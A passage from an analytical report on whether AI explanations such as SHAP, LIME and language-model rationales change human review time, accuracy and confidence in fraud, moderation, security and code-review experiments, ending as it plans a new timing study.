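Excluding the escalation penalty, analysts were actually 13 percent faster with the score and 26 percent slower with TreeSHAP. For complete beginners, practice would more than explain the score's entire benefit. But the analysts were professionals who already used the review system and had taken part in the 2021 experiment, so one of the lower rows is more realistic. With 1,000 previous cases, practice would account for about 1.5 of the 5.7 seconds saved with the score. It would also have made the slowdown with TreeSHAP look about 1 second smaller than it was.

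After this adjustment, the 26 percent slowdown is still hard to reconcile with the 2026 results. TreeSHAP is most similar to the versions that fill in absent features from all real cases or from real cases that resemble the one under review, and these had factors of only 1.01 and 1.05. The content of the explanations is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the larger slowdown in 2024. The merchant's analysts had a longer page and six features to check instead of four, and at least some of them did check. They also saw the explanations in one long block, while the 2026 participants saw them mixed with the control.

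Feedzai released all 3,735 reviews in the 2026 data, so researchers could test whether the slowdown fades with practice by fitting a model in which the effect of an explanation varies with the number of cases reviewed. If it does fade, the 2024 result may overstate the slowdown for analysts who use explanations every day.

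## Why an explanation costs or saves time, and results outside payment fraud

The three fraud analysts in the 2024 experiment used the explanations very differently, which helps explain why the lists slowed them down. Amarasinghe and colleagues interviewed them after the last reviews. One carefully read and double-checked every explanation. Another stopped using explanations that made no sense, and reviewed much faster that way. The third said a list could point to data worth a closer look, but considered it carefully only if the explanations consistently matched past experience.

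The analysts broadly agreed that they wanted reasons they could easily verify, either against the rest of the transaction or against their team's usual practices. Checking a feature could mean scrolling back up from the explanation panel to find it, so one analyst also asked for the important details in a single window.

The researchers did not measure how long each analyst spent on the list, so the interviews aren't enough to determine how much of the slowdown came from checking. The experiment may also have led analysts to check more than usual. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that some confirmed values they would not have checked in a live queue, and one analyst found the experiment much less stressful than real work because there were fewer transactions to get through. Under normal pressure, analysts might skip the list more often and lose less time to it.

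### When an explanation saves time

With an explanation on the screen, the average change in review time is roughly

$$\Delta T = r + c - p\,s$$

where $r$ is the time spent reading the explanation, $c$ is the time spent checking it, $p$ is the share of cases in which it points to the deciding detail, and $s$ is the search time it saves in those cases. Review gets faster only if $p\,s$ is larger than $r + c$.

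Suppose a list of six features takes 5 seconds to read and each feature takes 2 seconds to check. The list points to the deciding detail in 30 percent of cases, and saves 20 seconds of searching when it does. The result depends on how the analyst uses it:

| Analyst's habit | Reading and checking | Average search saved | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks all six features | 17 s | 6 s | +11 s |
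| Checks two features | 9 s | 6 s | +3 s |
| Glances at the list and ignores it | 1 s | 0 s | +1 s |

A team with one analyst of each kind would be 5 seconds slower per case with the list. If the list pointed to the deciding detail twice as often, the analyst who checks two features would be 3 seconds faster with the list than without it, but the one who checks everything would still be 5 seconds slower. That analyst would break even only if the list pointed to the deciding detail in 85 percent of cases.

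Making an explanation easier to check can help as much as improving its content. If the screen highlighted each value where it appears on the page, a check might take half a second instead of two seconds. The analyst who checks all six features would then lose only 2 seconds with the original list and save 4 seconds with the better one.

In the 2024 experiment, TreeSHAP slowed analysts about as much as random lists did. This suggests that $p\,s$ was close to zero for TreeSHAP, unless practice had made the random lists quicker to read.

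Research on how people use AI advice supports the idea that checking matters. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify a recommendation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that people used explanations more when the task was hard to do alone and less when the explanations were hard to understand. Some participants gave up money to work with an AI whose explanations were easier to follow. Both papers are about following bad advice rather than speed, so they support the mechanism but don't measure its effect on decision time.

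Checking time also depends on whether the analyst and the model agree. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, participants made a decision, saw the AI's suggestion, and then decided again. The second decision took about half as long when the AI agreed with the first. A fraud score in the review band rarely agrees so clearly with an analyst's decision.

The formula leaves out learning. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of earlier research, notes that explanations may help people learn faster, and that they may then no longer need the detail. A trainee could therefore lose time on early cases and make it up later. An experiment that compares only the reviews with and without explanations would measure just the initial loss.

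### Content moderation

Social media posts are a good test of this account because an explanation can mark the relevant words in the text itself. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Explainability and Hate Speech* with 25 professional moderators from Snapchat. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts, 800 in each of three arms. They saw only the post in one arm, the post and the general policy rule it supposedly broke in another, and the post with tags marking the offending words and their role in the third. For a post calling immigrants parasites, for example, the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

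The design addressed several problems in the fraud experiments. Moderators went through the arms in different orders, and each block of posts appeared in every arm equally often. The researchers timed each post from when it appeared until the moderator moved to the next one. They discarded the first 20 posts in each arm, to give moderators time to adjust, and any time more than three standard deviations from that moderator's average.

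| | Policy rule | Tagged words |
|---|---|---|
| Change in time per post | +0.02 s | −1.34 s |
| Moderators who became significantly faster | 5 | 9 |
| No significant change | 13 | 13 |
| Moderators who became significantly slower | 7 | 3 |
| Used the explanations consistently | 2 | 15 |
| Used them only when in doubt | 20 | 8 |
| Ignored them | 3 | 2 |

The moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on a post, so the tags saved 7.4 percent of that time. Someone who reviews 1,000 posts would save about 22 minutes. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy.

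This fits the search-and-checking account well. Professional moderators know the policy, so quoting a rule saves them no searching, and most barely looked at the quoted rule. The tags add little time because they sit on words the moderator has to read anyway. They also couldn't save much time, since moderators said they still needed to read the whole post for context.

However, the tags were not post-hoc explanations of a model's score. They came from human annotators, because the best available model for producing them had an F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false tags, of only 53 percent. The researchers also added errors on purpose. In 10 percent of cases the post was harmless but had tags that made it look like a violation, and in another 10 percent the post broke the rules but had the wrong tags. The experiment therefore measures the effect that fairly good tags could have.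 The 53 percent figure dates from 2022, and current language models may well do better.

The baseline was also the post alone, without a model's verdict. Since the tags imply that the post breaks the rules, some of the time saved could come from that verdict rather than the explanation. The policy-rule arm makes this less likely, because the rule implied the same verdict and saved no time.

The estimate is less certain than its standard error of 0.32 seconds suggests. The statistical model includes differences in speed between moderators, but only a single effect of tags for everyone. Nine people were significantly faster with tags and three were significantly slower, so a uniform effect looks doubtful, and a different group of 25 might have had a noticeably different average.

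Practice probably explains some of the variation between moderators. All three who slowed down saw the tagged posts first, when the dataset was still new to them. Seven of the nine who sped up saw them later. Because the order varied, practice affects the individual results more than the overall average.

### Security alerts

Analysts in security operations centres triage alerts about possible attacks on an organisation's networks, separating real threats from false alarms. Explanations seem promising here because the evidence is often spread across several logs. Two of the best-known user studies asked analysts about explanations but did not time them.

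*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 248 security professionals and interviewed 24. The interviewees preferred evidence they could recognise immediately, such as a known malicious domain, along with a recommended next step. One said that "diving into deep algorithm explanations slows me down", and another ignored long explanations during triage. These are opinions about speed, but they match what the fraud analysts wanted.

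The paper's only triage times are in a box near the end, which gives an average of 4.1 minutes per alert with basic explanations and 3.3 minutes with CORTEX, the researchers' proposed system for adapting explanations to an analyst's role. These figures may be only an illustration, because the box is in a passage that proposes ways to evaluate explanations and doesn't give the number of analysts, and the methods section describes only the survey and interviews. Even if the figures came from a real test, both groups had explanations, so the difference would show the benefit of one design over another rather than the benefit of having an explanation.

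In *Towards XAI in the SOC* (2022), Eriksson and Grov, of the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, interviewed ten people who work in or support security operations centres. They compared an alert from a handwritten detection rule with neural network alerts explained by SHAP or LIME. The rule raised an alert if one address sent more than 50 connection requests in a second. The SHAP table listed three technical features of the network traffic with their importance scores.

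Eriksson and Grov did not time the participants either. As a group, the participants saw no advantage in analysis time for either kind of alert, and they thought the neural network's alerts required more knowledge and analytical skill. But one participant said that SHAP and LIME sped up the work by revealing features that would otherwise have gone unchecked. This could plausibly save search time, but analysts also need time to understand a new feature.

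### The ExTriage result

By far the largest reported saving from SHAP explanations is for a security tool called ExTriage. Poinkar and Kazi (2026), in *An Explainable AI-Based Alert Triage Framework for Security Operations Centres*, report that it reduced triage from 47 to 8.2 seconds per alert. They tested it with 24 professional analysts, using 30 alerts in each of three conditions:

| What analysts saw | Mean time per alert |
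|---|---|
| The model's label | 47.3 s |
| The label and a SHAP explanation | 15.4 s |
| The label, a SHAP explanation and a counterfactual | 8.2 s |

A counterfactual is a sentence describing what would have to be different for the model to give another answer. In ExTriage, it might state that the alert would have been less severe if one feature had a lower value.

Based on this description, the baseline is appropriate because analysts saw the model's label in every condition, so the comparison separates the effect of the explanations from that of the classifier. SHAP accounts for 31.9 of the 39.1 seconds saved, and the counterfactual accounts for the other 7.2.

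But the paper describes the baseline inconsistently. Its performance summary calls the 47-second condition the "Analyst-Only Baseline" and compares it with "Human + XAI-Triage". If analysts worked without a label in that condition, the saving includes the benefit of the model's prediction and possibly of other parts of the tool. The detailed description of the three conditions makes it more likely that analysts saw only the label, but the difference is important enough that the paper should state it explicitly.

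Poinkar and Kazi also do not report the order of the conditions, when timing started and stopped, or whether analysts saw the same alerts more than once. If everyone began with labels only, practice would have sped up the later reviews with explanations. If analysts saw the same alerts again, they could have remembered the answers.

The full system took a median of 3.8 seconds to produce its output, and it is unclear whether the recorded decision times include this wait. If they do, analysts had an average of 4.4 seconds to read the label, the SHAP chart and the counterfactual, and then decide. If they don't, the real time per alert was closer to 12 seconds, still far below 47 seconds.

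An explanation could in principle save this much time. Without one, an analyst might spend most of the 47 seconds looking through traffic data, which the SHAP chart could make unnecessary. ExTriage's classifier was also right about 98 percent of the time on its test data, so an analyst could follow it with little checking and usually be correct. The fraud analysts could not rely on their model in this way, because their queue contained the cases where its predictions were uncertain.

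The paper's estimate of the wider benefit doesn't match its own measurements, though. The estimate is that 600 fewer false positives would save about 30 hours of work at a centre with 5,000 alerts a day. That requires three minutes per false positive, but at the measured 47.3 seconds the saving would be about 8 hours. Given this discrepancy and the missing details about the experiment, the ExTriage result justifies running a better-documented test but isn't a good basis for predicting savings elsewhere.

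### Explanations written by language models

A language model can give its reasons in ordinary sentences, which may be easier to understand than a list of feature contributions but usually take longer to read. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), reading the explanations clearly took more time than they saved. In the experiment, 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 gave them a verdict, either alone or with a written reason, highlighted phrases, or both.

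| What participants saw | Tutors | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 6.65 s | 7.24 s |
| Verdict only | 5.88 s | 6.87 s |
| Verdict and written reason | 10.34 s | 11.88 s |
| Verdict and highlights | 11.11 s | 12.56 s |
| Verdict, reason and highlights | 11.86 s | 12.10 s |

Participants took 4 to 6 seconds longer with every kind of explanation than with the verdict alone, and their accuracy did not improve significantly. They did the conditions in a balanced order, so practice is unlikely to explain the difference in time.

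The result for highlights is surprising because marked words saved time in the Snapchat experiment. One likely reason is that these decisions took only 6 or 7 seconds to begin with, so there was little searching for the highlights to save. Participants may also have stopped to work out why GPT-4 had chosen those phrases. In the Snapchat experiment, the moderators' task took nearly three times as long, and the tags named the exact policy category.

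Chen and colleagues measured time from one submission to the next, which included breaks and lost connections, so they removed outliers. Their reported statistics imply that only 58 of the 95 participants remained in the main analysis of time. Still, the slowdown was large and similar in both groups.

An explanation can replace more of a reviewer's own work when the task is longer, but an experiment on code review found no statistically significant differences in time. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, asked 34 people with programming experience to accept or reject nine proposed changes to Python code. GPT-4o recommended a decision each time. Participants took an average of 164 seconds with only the recommendation, 148 seconds with written feedback as well, and 166 seconds with feedback and detailed explanations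 attached to the code.

The feedback averaged 320 words, which would take more than a minute to read in full at 250 words per minute. Participants with feedback were, if anything, 16 seconds faster, so they must have skimmed it or used it in place of some of their own inspection. They also had to type a reason for every decision before the clock stopped, and the feedback may have helped them write that reason without speeding up the review itself.

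A shuffling error makes these times harder to interpret. The researchers meant to assign the code changes to the three conditions at random, but some sets of changes appeared too often with certain conditions, so the code in the feedback condition may have been somewhat easier or harder than in the others. Given this error and only 34 participants, the results are consistent with either a useful time saving or a similar loss.

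*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* started timing each decision only after the explanation had fully appeared, so its measurements leave out much of the reading time. Its 320 participants predicted people's incomes or students' results with help from GPT-4o. The explanations appeared word by word, with an average delay of about 0.06 seconds per word, so a 100-word explanation took around 6 seconds that were not counted. The study found no clear slowdown with neutrally worded explanations, but this doesn't show that they took no extra time.

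Language models may save reviewers the most time on long documents. *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (2025) describes a tool that helps researchers decide whether to include a scientific article in a review of the evidence. The tool highlights relevant passages, and a language model assesses each one against the inclusion criteria and gives a reason. In a pilot with three expert reviewers, the average time per article fell from 20 minutes to under 1 minute.

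The pilot compared the tool with manual review, so it measured the effect of the whole tool. All of the saving could come from the tool finding and judging the passages, with the written reasons adding nothing or even slowing reviewers by a few seconds. The pilot still illustrates conditions in which an explanation should work well. Most of the 20 minutes was presumably spent searching a long text, while a reviewer can check a highlighted passage in moments.

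### Comparing times across tasks

Reviews show that studies of explainable AI often measure time, but their lists of these studies don't show whether the explanations made people faster. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) lists ten studies that recorded time on task. For medicine, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists several studies that measured completion time or decision time. One measured how long participants took to agree or disagree with the system, and another compared completion times across four conditions.

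An average effect from a meta-analysis would be hard to interpret. As *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* points out, the time needed to accept a song recommendation has little in common with the time needed to find a bug in a program. Studies also differ in their baselines and in what they count in the measured time. Averaging the results of ExTriage and the tutoring experiment would give a moderate time saving that matches neither result.

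Two simpler experiments found that explanations had little effect on decision time. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that adding an explanation to a prediction did not meaningfully increase reaction time. The dataset had a larger effect. Participants took 1.6 seconds longer on cases about income than on cases from a criminal-justice dataset, probably because the income cases had more variables to read. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), people inspecting product images averaged 4.50 seconds with explanations and 4.61 seconds with the AI's prediction alone, not a significant difference.

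Percentages make it easier to compare the studies that report mean times. The baseline in this table is the model's prediction alone, except in content moderation, where it is the post alone.

| Task | Time without explanation | Change with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Product inspection | 4.6 s | −2% |
| Judging a tutor's praise | 6–7 s | +73% to +102% |
| Content moderation, policy rule | 18 s | 0% |
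| Content moderation, tagged words | 18 s | −7% |
| Security alerts, SHAP | 47 s | −67% |
| Security alerts, SHAP and counterfactual | 47 s | −83% |
| Code review, feedback | 164 s | −10% |
| Code review, feedback and detailed explanations | 164 s | +1% |

Explanations don't reliably save more time on reviews that take longer. Code review took the most time, but reviewers spend much of that time working out what the code does, and an explanation that points to the right line doesn't do that for them. Similarly, a payment analyst can find mismatched addresses in a few seconds and still have to decide whether the customer is a thief or someone sending a present.

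## Weighing seconds against correct decisions and confidence

Decision times mean little without a measure of decision quality, because an analyst could work quickly by approving every case unread. In 2021, Jesus and colleagues found that the model's score cut average review time by a quarter, but accuracy fell from 62.0 to 51.0 percent. When analysts had both the score and an explanation, accuracy was between 56.5 and 59.7 percent, depending on the explanation method.

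People can save time by checking less. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), participants solved logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens. One group saw an AI's recommendation and explanation from the start. Time pressure cut this group's time per puzzle from 76 seconds to 41 and raised its rate of over-reliance on the AI from 41 to 59 percent, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 77 to 74 percent. On hard puzzles, the participants most prone to over-reliance were slower but more accurate when they had to answer before seeing the recommendation, scoring 70 percent instead of 55.

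Speed and accuracy can also improve together. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), a tool that pointed people to the relevant features of a security alert raised accuracy from 65.4 to 86.5 percent and cut the average time from 187 to 142 seconds. The published test statistics imply only 13 participants, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The result is still plausible, because someone who looks in the right place first can be quicker and more often right.

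### Why the score lowered accuracy in 2021 and raised it in 2024

In 2024, Amarasinghe and colleagues found that the model's score made analysts faster and raised their accuracy from 76.6 to 82.2 percent (p = 0.03). Adding explanations made no significant difference.

| Arm | Accuracy, 2021 | Fraud caught, 2021 | Good orders rejected, 2021 | Accuracy, 2024 | Fraud caught, 2024 | Good orders rejected, 2024 |
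|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% |
| Score only | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% |
| LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% |
| SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% |
| TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% |
| Random list | – | – | – | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% |
| Irrelevant list | – | – | – | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% |

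The studies differ most obviously in their share of fraud, which was about half in 2021 and 15 percent in 2024. Accuracy depends heavily on this share because analysts were much better at recognising good orders than at catching fraud. If the 2021 analysts had caught the same proportion of fraud and rejected the same proportion of good orders in a queue with 15 percent fraud, their accuracy would have been 77.0 percent with data only, 72.1 percent with the score, and 78 to 81 percent with explanations.

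The fraud rate therefore explains why accuracy was so low in 2021, but not why showing the score reduced it. It also undermines the 2021 finding that analysts were most accurate with the data alone, because at the real fraud rate their accuracy would have been higher with any of the three explanation methods.

The 2021 study is also weak evidence that the score does any harm. The published rates imply that 53 percent of the score-only transactions were fraudulent, compared with 46 percent of the data-only ones. This made the score-only sample harder and accounts for about a third of the 11-point drop. If 15 percent of transactions were fraudulent, the remaining drop would be 5 points, with a standard error of about 5.

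The analysts seem to have kept expecting little fraud in the balanced 2021 sample, as Amarasinghe and colleagues suspected. When shown only the data, they rejected 25 percent of transactions in 2021 and 22 percent in 2024, although fraud was about three times as common in the 2021 sample.

People usually adjust when they know how common their target is. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells and knew what share to expect. The students missed 51.1 percent of the cancerous cells when these made up a tenth of the images. As the share rose, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms. The fraud analysts, by contrast, caught less fraud in 2021, when there was more of it.

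Mistaken expectations affected every arm in 2021, though, so they don't directly explain why the score made things worse. Jesus and colleagues suggest that scores in the review band are too uncertain to help, but they were just as uncertain in 2024. The new option to escalate doesn't explain the 2024 gain either, because counting escalated cases as correct favoured the data-only arm, where analysts escalated more. The analysts may have learned to use the score better after their first experiment, or the 2021 drop may have been partly chance. Several things changed at once between the two experiments, and no later experiment has tested their effects separately.

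### Percent dollar regret

Accuracy is a poor measure of analysts' performance when most orders are legitimate. In the 2024 experiment, an analyst who approved every order would have been right about 85 percent of the time, more often than the real analysts in any arm. Accuracy also gives a $5 order the same weight as a $500 one.

Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore used percent dollar regret, the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned:

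$$\text{PDR} = \frac{\sum_{\text{good orders rejected}} (\beta + \delta\lambda)\,v \;+ \sum_{\text{frauds approved}} \alpha\,v}{\sum_{\text{all good orders}} (1 + \lambda)\,v}$$

Here $v$ is the value of the transaction. The other terms are weights that the researchers chose from the merchant's data and conversations with the analysts:

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ | A good customer's future purchases, as a multiple of this one | 3 |
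| $\beta$ | Chance that a wrong rejection loses this sale | 0.5 |
| $\delta$ | Chance that a wrong rejection loses the customer for good | 0.1 |
| $\alpha$ | Cost of a missed fraud, as a multiple of the transaction | 3 |

Customers returned an average of 2.3 times within a year, so the researchers set $\lambda$ at 3 to cover several years. They set $\beta$ at 0.5 because a rejected customer may pay with another card, and they couldn't tell from the data how often this happened. The cost of a missed fraud includes the goods, the card processor's charges, and the risk of attracting more fraud.

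With these weights, rejecting a good order costs $0.5 + 0.1 \times 3 = 0.8$ times its value, and missing a fraud costs 3 times its value. Suppose three good orders are worth $100, $60 and $40, and a fraudulent one is worth $50. Perfect decisions would earn $200 \times 4 = 800$ dollars, including future purchases. An analyst who rejects the fraud and the $40 order gets three of the four decisions right and loses $32, a regret of 4 percent. An analyst who approves all four orders also gets three right but loses $150, a regret of almost 19 percent.

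Amarasinghe and colleagues give the missed-fraud weight as $\alpha = -3$, although the longer version of their study describes it as a penalty of three times the transaction value. Their formula adds this term to the losses, so a weight of −3 would make every missed fraud reduce the regret. The minus sign makes sense if $\alpha$ stands for revenue, since a missed fraud loses the merchant three times its value, but then the formula should subtract the term.

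This looks like an error in the notation, not in the results. The published regret for the score-only arm is 8.9 percent. If all transactions had the same value, that arm's published error rates would give a regret of 9.1 percent with a weight of 3 and about −4 percent with a weight of −3.

Regret did not differ significantly between any two arms. It was 9.5 percent with data only and 8.9 percent with the score. With explanations, it was 9.7 percent for TreeSHAP, 10.0 for TreeInterpreter and 11.6 for LIME. With placebos, it was 9.0 percent for random lists and 9.7 for irrelevant ones. The differences remained nonsignificant under every combination of weights tested, including missed-fraud costs from 1 to 6 times the transaction value.

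The score's gain in accuracy almost disappears on this measure because it came from rejecting fewer good orders, and rejecting a good order costs less than approving a fraudulent one. Analysts had both their highest accuracy and their highest regret with LIME, because they rejected few good orders but let more fraud through than with the score alone.

With only about 75 frauds in each arm, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in regret. Analysts caught 49 percent of the fraud with the score alone and 38 to 41 percent with the three explanation methods. Chance could produce this gap, but if the gap is real, it would be expensive. The 2021 study gives some reason to doubt that it is real, because analysts in that study caught slightly more fraud with explanations than with the score alone.

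There is also a theoretical reason to expect little improvement in the decisions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an explanation can't help an ideal decision-maker who already has the model's inputs and its prediction, because it is calculated entirely from those two things. To help a real analyst, an explanation has to either point out something they may have overlooked on the page or list a feature that the page doesn't show, and there is little evidence that it does either. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found no significant improvement from explanations.

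### Feeling faster and feeling sure

In the 2021 study, Jesus and colleagues asked the analysts whether each explanation had helped them decide faster. The answers for LIME differed significantly from those for the other two methods, and Jesus and colleagues describe it as the analysts' least favourite. LIME also had the longest mean time of the three, so the analysts may have been roughly right about which explanation was slowest.

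Those impressions can't show that any explanation saved time, because to answer the question an analyst has to imagine reviewing the same transaction without the list. Many of the answers were neutral, and no method was measurably faster than the score alone.

The 2024 study measured confidence in every arm, so the arms can be compared. Analysts said they were sure of their decision in 12 percent of cases with data only and 24 percent with the score. With explanations, the figure was 27 percent for TreeSHAP, 33 percent for TreeInterpreter and 36 percent for LIME, and the increases over the score were significant for TreeInterpreter and LIME. Analysts rated the available information as high quality in 54 percent of cases with the score and 60 to 68 percent with explanations.

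The score raised analysts' confidence, and they escalated cases less than half as often. Explanations raised confidence further but did not significantly change escalation or decision quality. Analysts rated LIME best for both confidence and information, though it had been their least favourite in 2021 and now had the highest regret.

Confidence grew from stage to stage, so practice might explain some of the rise. It can't explain all of it, because confidence fell back to about the level of the score-only arm in the last stage, when analysts saw the placebo lists. Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that recognising the poor lists didn't help analysts make better decisions.

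Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found a similar gap in 2026. They report confidence as odds ratios, where 1 means no change from the control arm. The largest was 1.58, for the version of SHAP that fills in absent features from similar cases. If 40 percent of decisions would otherwise get the top confidence rating, this odds ratio would raise the share to about 51 percent.

All eight versions had confidence ratios above 1, but only three of the increases would remain significant after a Holm correction, so the researchers' description of the effect as "consistently" present is a little strong. Accuracy ratios ranged from 0.76 to 1.19, and none differed significantly from 1. Participants found the version that draws each absent feature separately the clearest, with an odds ratio of 1.52 relative to the average, but it had no significant effect on confidence. They found the zero version the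 most confusing, with an odds ratio of 0.57.

The researchers warn of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when it is wrong. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a reason to worry about this, but direct evidence would have to show that people accepted more wrong scores when an explanation came with them. The accuracy estimates are also imprecise. For the version with the largest effect on confidence, the 95 percent interval for the odds ratio of a correct decision runs from about 0.68 to 1.44. For someone who is normally right 80 percent of the time, that means an accuracy between 73 and 85 percent.

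In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the AI's answer and its explanation within the same decision. Their 27 participants solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0 percent to 49.8 percent after the AI's answer and was 48.8 percent after the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, went from 3.66 to 3.61 and then 3.81. The AI's answer improved accuracy, and the explanation step made people more confident, though some of that increase might have come from a third look at the puzzle.

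The same researchers got a very different result with written logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants were right 48.5 percent of the time with the AI's answer alone and 72.5 percent with an explanation from a language model. They also corrected more of the AI's mistakes. A reader can check a verbal argument step by step, which is much harder with a list of features and their contributions.

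Explanations don't always raise confidence, either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found almost identical confidence ratings with and without them, between 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people labelling news articles became more confident after seeing an AI's prediction and explanation, but the prediction alone could have caused the increase. Their agreement with the reference labels rose only from 47 to about 50 percent.

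### Confidence and audit trails as benefits in themselves

Greater confidence may be worth extra review time even if decisions stay the same, as long as the confidence is justified. Analysts who doubt themselves all day may find the job more stressful and may escalate cases they could have settled. But an analyst who is wrongly sure of a decision has no reason to escalate it, so the senior analyst never gets the chance to catch the mistake. In the 2024 experiment, explanations did not reduce the number of cases analysts escalated compared with the score alone.

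Auditability is a stronger argument for explanations. *FAA Framework* (2025), on an AI system for investigating card fraud, notes that investigators have to document their evidence and explain cases to others, such as the police. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues included short written reasons in their display because real compliance rules require something similar. An organisation under such rules may need explanations regardless of how they affect review times.

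Explanations don't necessarily need to appear during the review. The software can calculate an explanation, store it with the case, and display it only if someone asks. This meets the need for a record of the model's score without giving the analyst more to read. However, a SHAP list explains only why the model gave a transaction its score, so an auditor who wants to know why the analyst rejected the transaction needs a note from the analyst.

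### When ten extra seconds pay for themselves

An explanation that slows analysts down can still save time overall if it leads them to escalate fewer cases. If it adds $d$ seconds to each review and an escalation takes $\tau$ seconds of a senior analyst's time, the escalation rate has to fall by

$$\Delta e = \frac{d}{\tau}$$

If reading the explanation adds 10 seconds per case and an escalation takes 600 seconds, the escalation rate would have to fall by 10/600, or about 1.7 percentage points, to make up the time. In a batch of 500 cases, the analysts would spend an extra 5,000 seconds reading and would have to escalate about eight fewer cases to break even.

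Breaking even was almost impossible in the 2024 queue. Analysts escalated only 2.2 percent of cases with the score alone, so the explanation would have had to eliminate three-quarters of all escalations. In a queue with a 10 percent escalation rate, it would only have to eliminate a sixth. The break-even point falls if escalations take longer. At 1,800 seconds each, cutting the escalation rate by about 0.6 percentage points would be enough.

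If a senior analyst's time costs twice as much, the cut needed to break even on money halves to about 0.8 points. But the eight cases that no longer reach a senior analyst are probably hard, and the analysts will get some of them wrong. An explanation that only breaks even on time therefore leaves the merchant worse off, unless it also helps analysts decide those cases correctly.

Preventing mistakes can easily matter more than saving seconds. If an analyst costs $30 an hour, ten extra seconds per case cost about 8 cents. With the weights from the regret formula, missing a $100 fraud costs $300, so the explanation would pay for itself if it prevented one such miss in every 3,600 cases. At the 2024 rates, analysts with the score alone would miss about 270 frauds in that many cases.

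By the same arithmetic, if the lower catch rate with TreeSHAP was real, analysts would miss nearly 60 more frauds over those 3,600 cases, which would cost far more than the extra reading time. With 500 cases per arm, the 2024 experiment was large enough to detect a 16-second delay but far too small to detect the changes in missed fraud that would determine whether the delay was worth it.

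## Planning a new decision-time experiment

Suppose thirty analysts at a payments company use a review screen that shows a risk score and a panel of SHAP explanations. The company wants to know whether the panel saves enough time to be worth keeping. One experiment can answer this if the company settles the details before collecting data.

### The smallest saving that matters

The panel costs $15,000 a month to license and maintain, and analyst time costs $30 an hour, so the panel has to save 500 hours a month to pay for itself. The analysts review 360,000 cases a month, at about 45 seconds each, so the panel has to save 5 seconds per case to break even.

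In *Sample Size Justification*, Lakens considers a figure like this the strongest basis for choosing a sample size. The company can work out which effects would change its decision, even though nobody knows the panel's true effect in advance.

### Rules to write down first

| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Arms | Score only, and score with panel |
| Cases | Closed cases with known outcomes, at the queue's real fraud rate, each shown once |
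| Order | Software picks the screen at random for each case, with equal numbers per analyst |
| Clock | Starts when the whole page is visible, stops when the analyst approves, rejects or escalates |
| Escalations | Counted separately, with no time penalty |
| Warm-up | The first 20 cases on each screen don't count |
| Very long reviews | Anything over ten minutes counts as ten minutes |
| Main test | Mean time with the panel minus mean time without it, calculated for each analyst, then a t-test on the thirty differences |
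| Second test | Share of fraud caught on each screen |

These analysts already use the panel every day, so the screen without it will be unfamiliar. If 20 warm-up cases are too few for them to get used to it, the experiment will favour the panel. Carry-over is unavoidable with analysts who know the panel well, so the result will apply to experienced staff. New recruits might need the panel more.

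Amarasinghe and colleagues recommend that the instructions remind analysts to treat the test cases like any others and to aim for their usual targets, which should discourage extra checking.

Leaving the rule for long reviews open is risky. In *Flexibility in reaction time analysis*, Morís Fernández and Vadillo (2020) simulated what happens when researchers can choose among several common ways of handling outliers and skewed times, and found that combining these choices could easily raise the false-positive rate to 17 percent.

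*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) is a good model for planning such an experiment. It tested how people perform when some of the explanations they see are wrong. The study's exclusion rules were registered before data collection, and no participant met any of them. With 50 people per group, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting an 8.6-point difference in accuracy, and an 89 percent chance of ruling out a 10-point loss if there was really no loss.

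### How many cases

For a comparison of two means, Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the formula

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2 \times 2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

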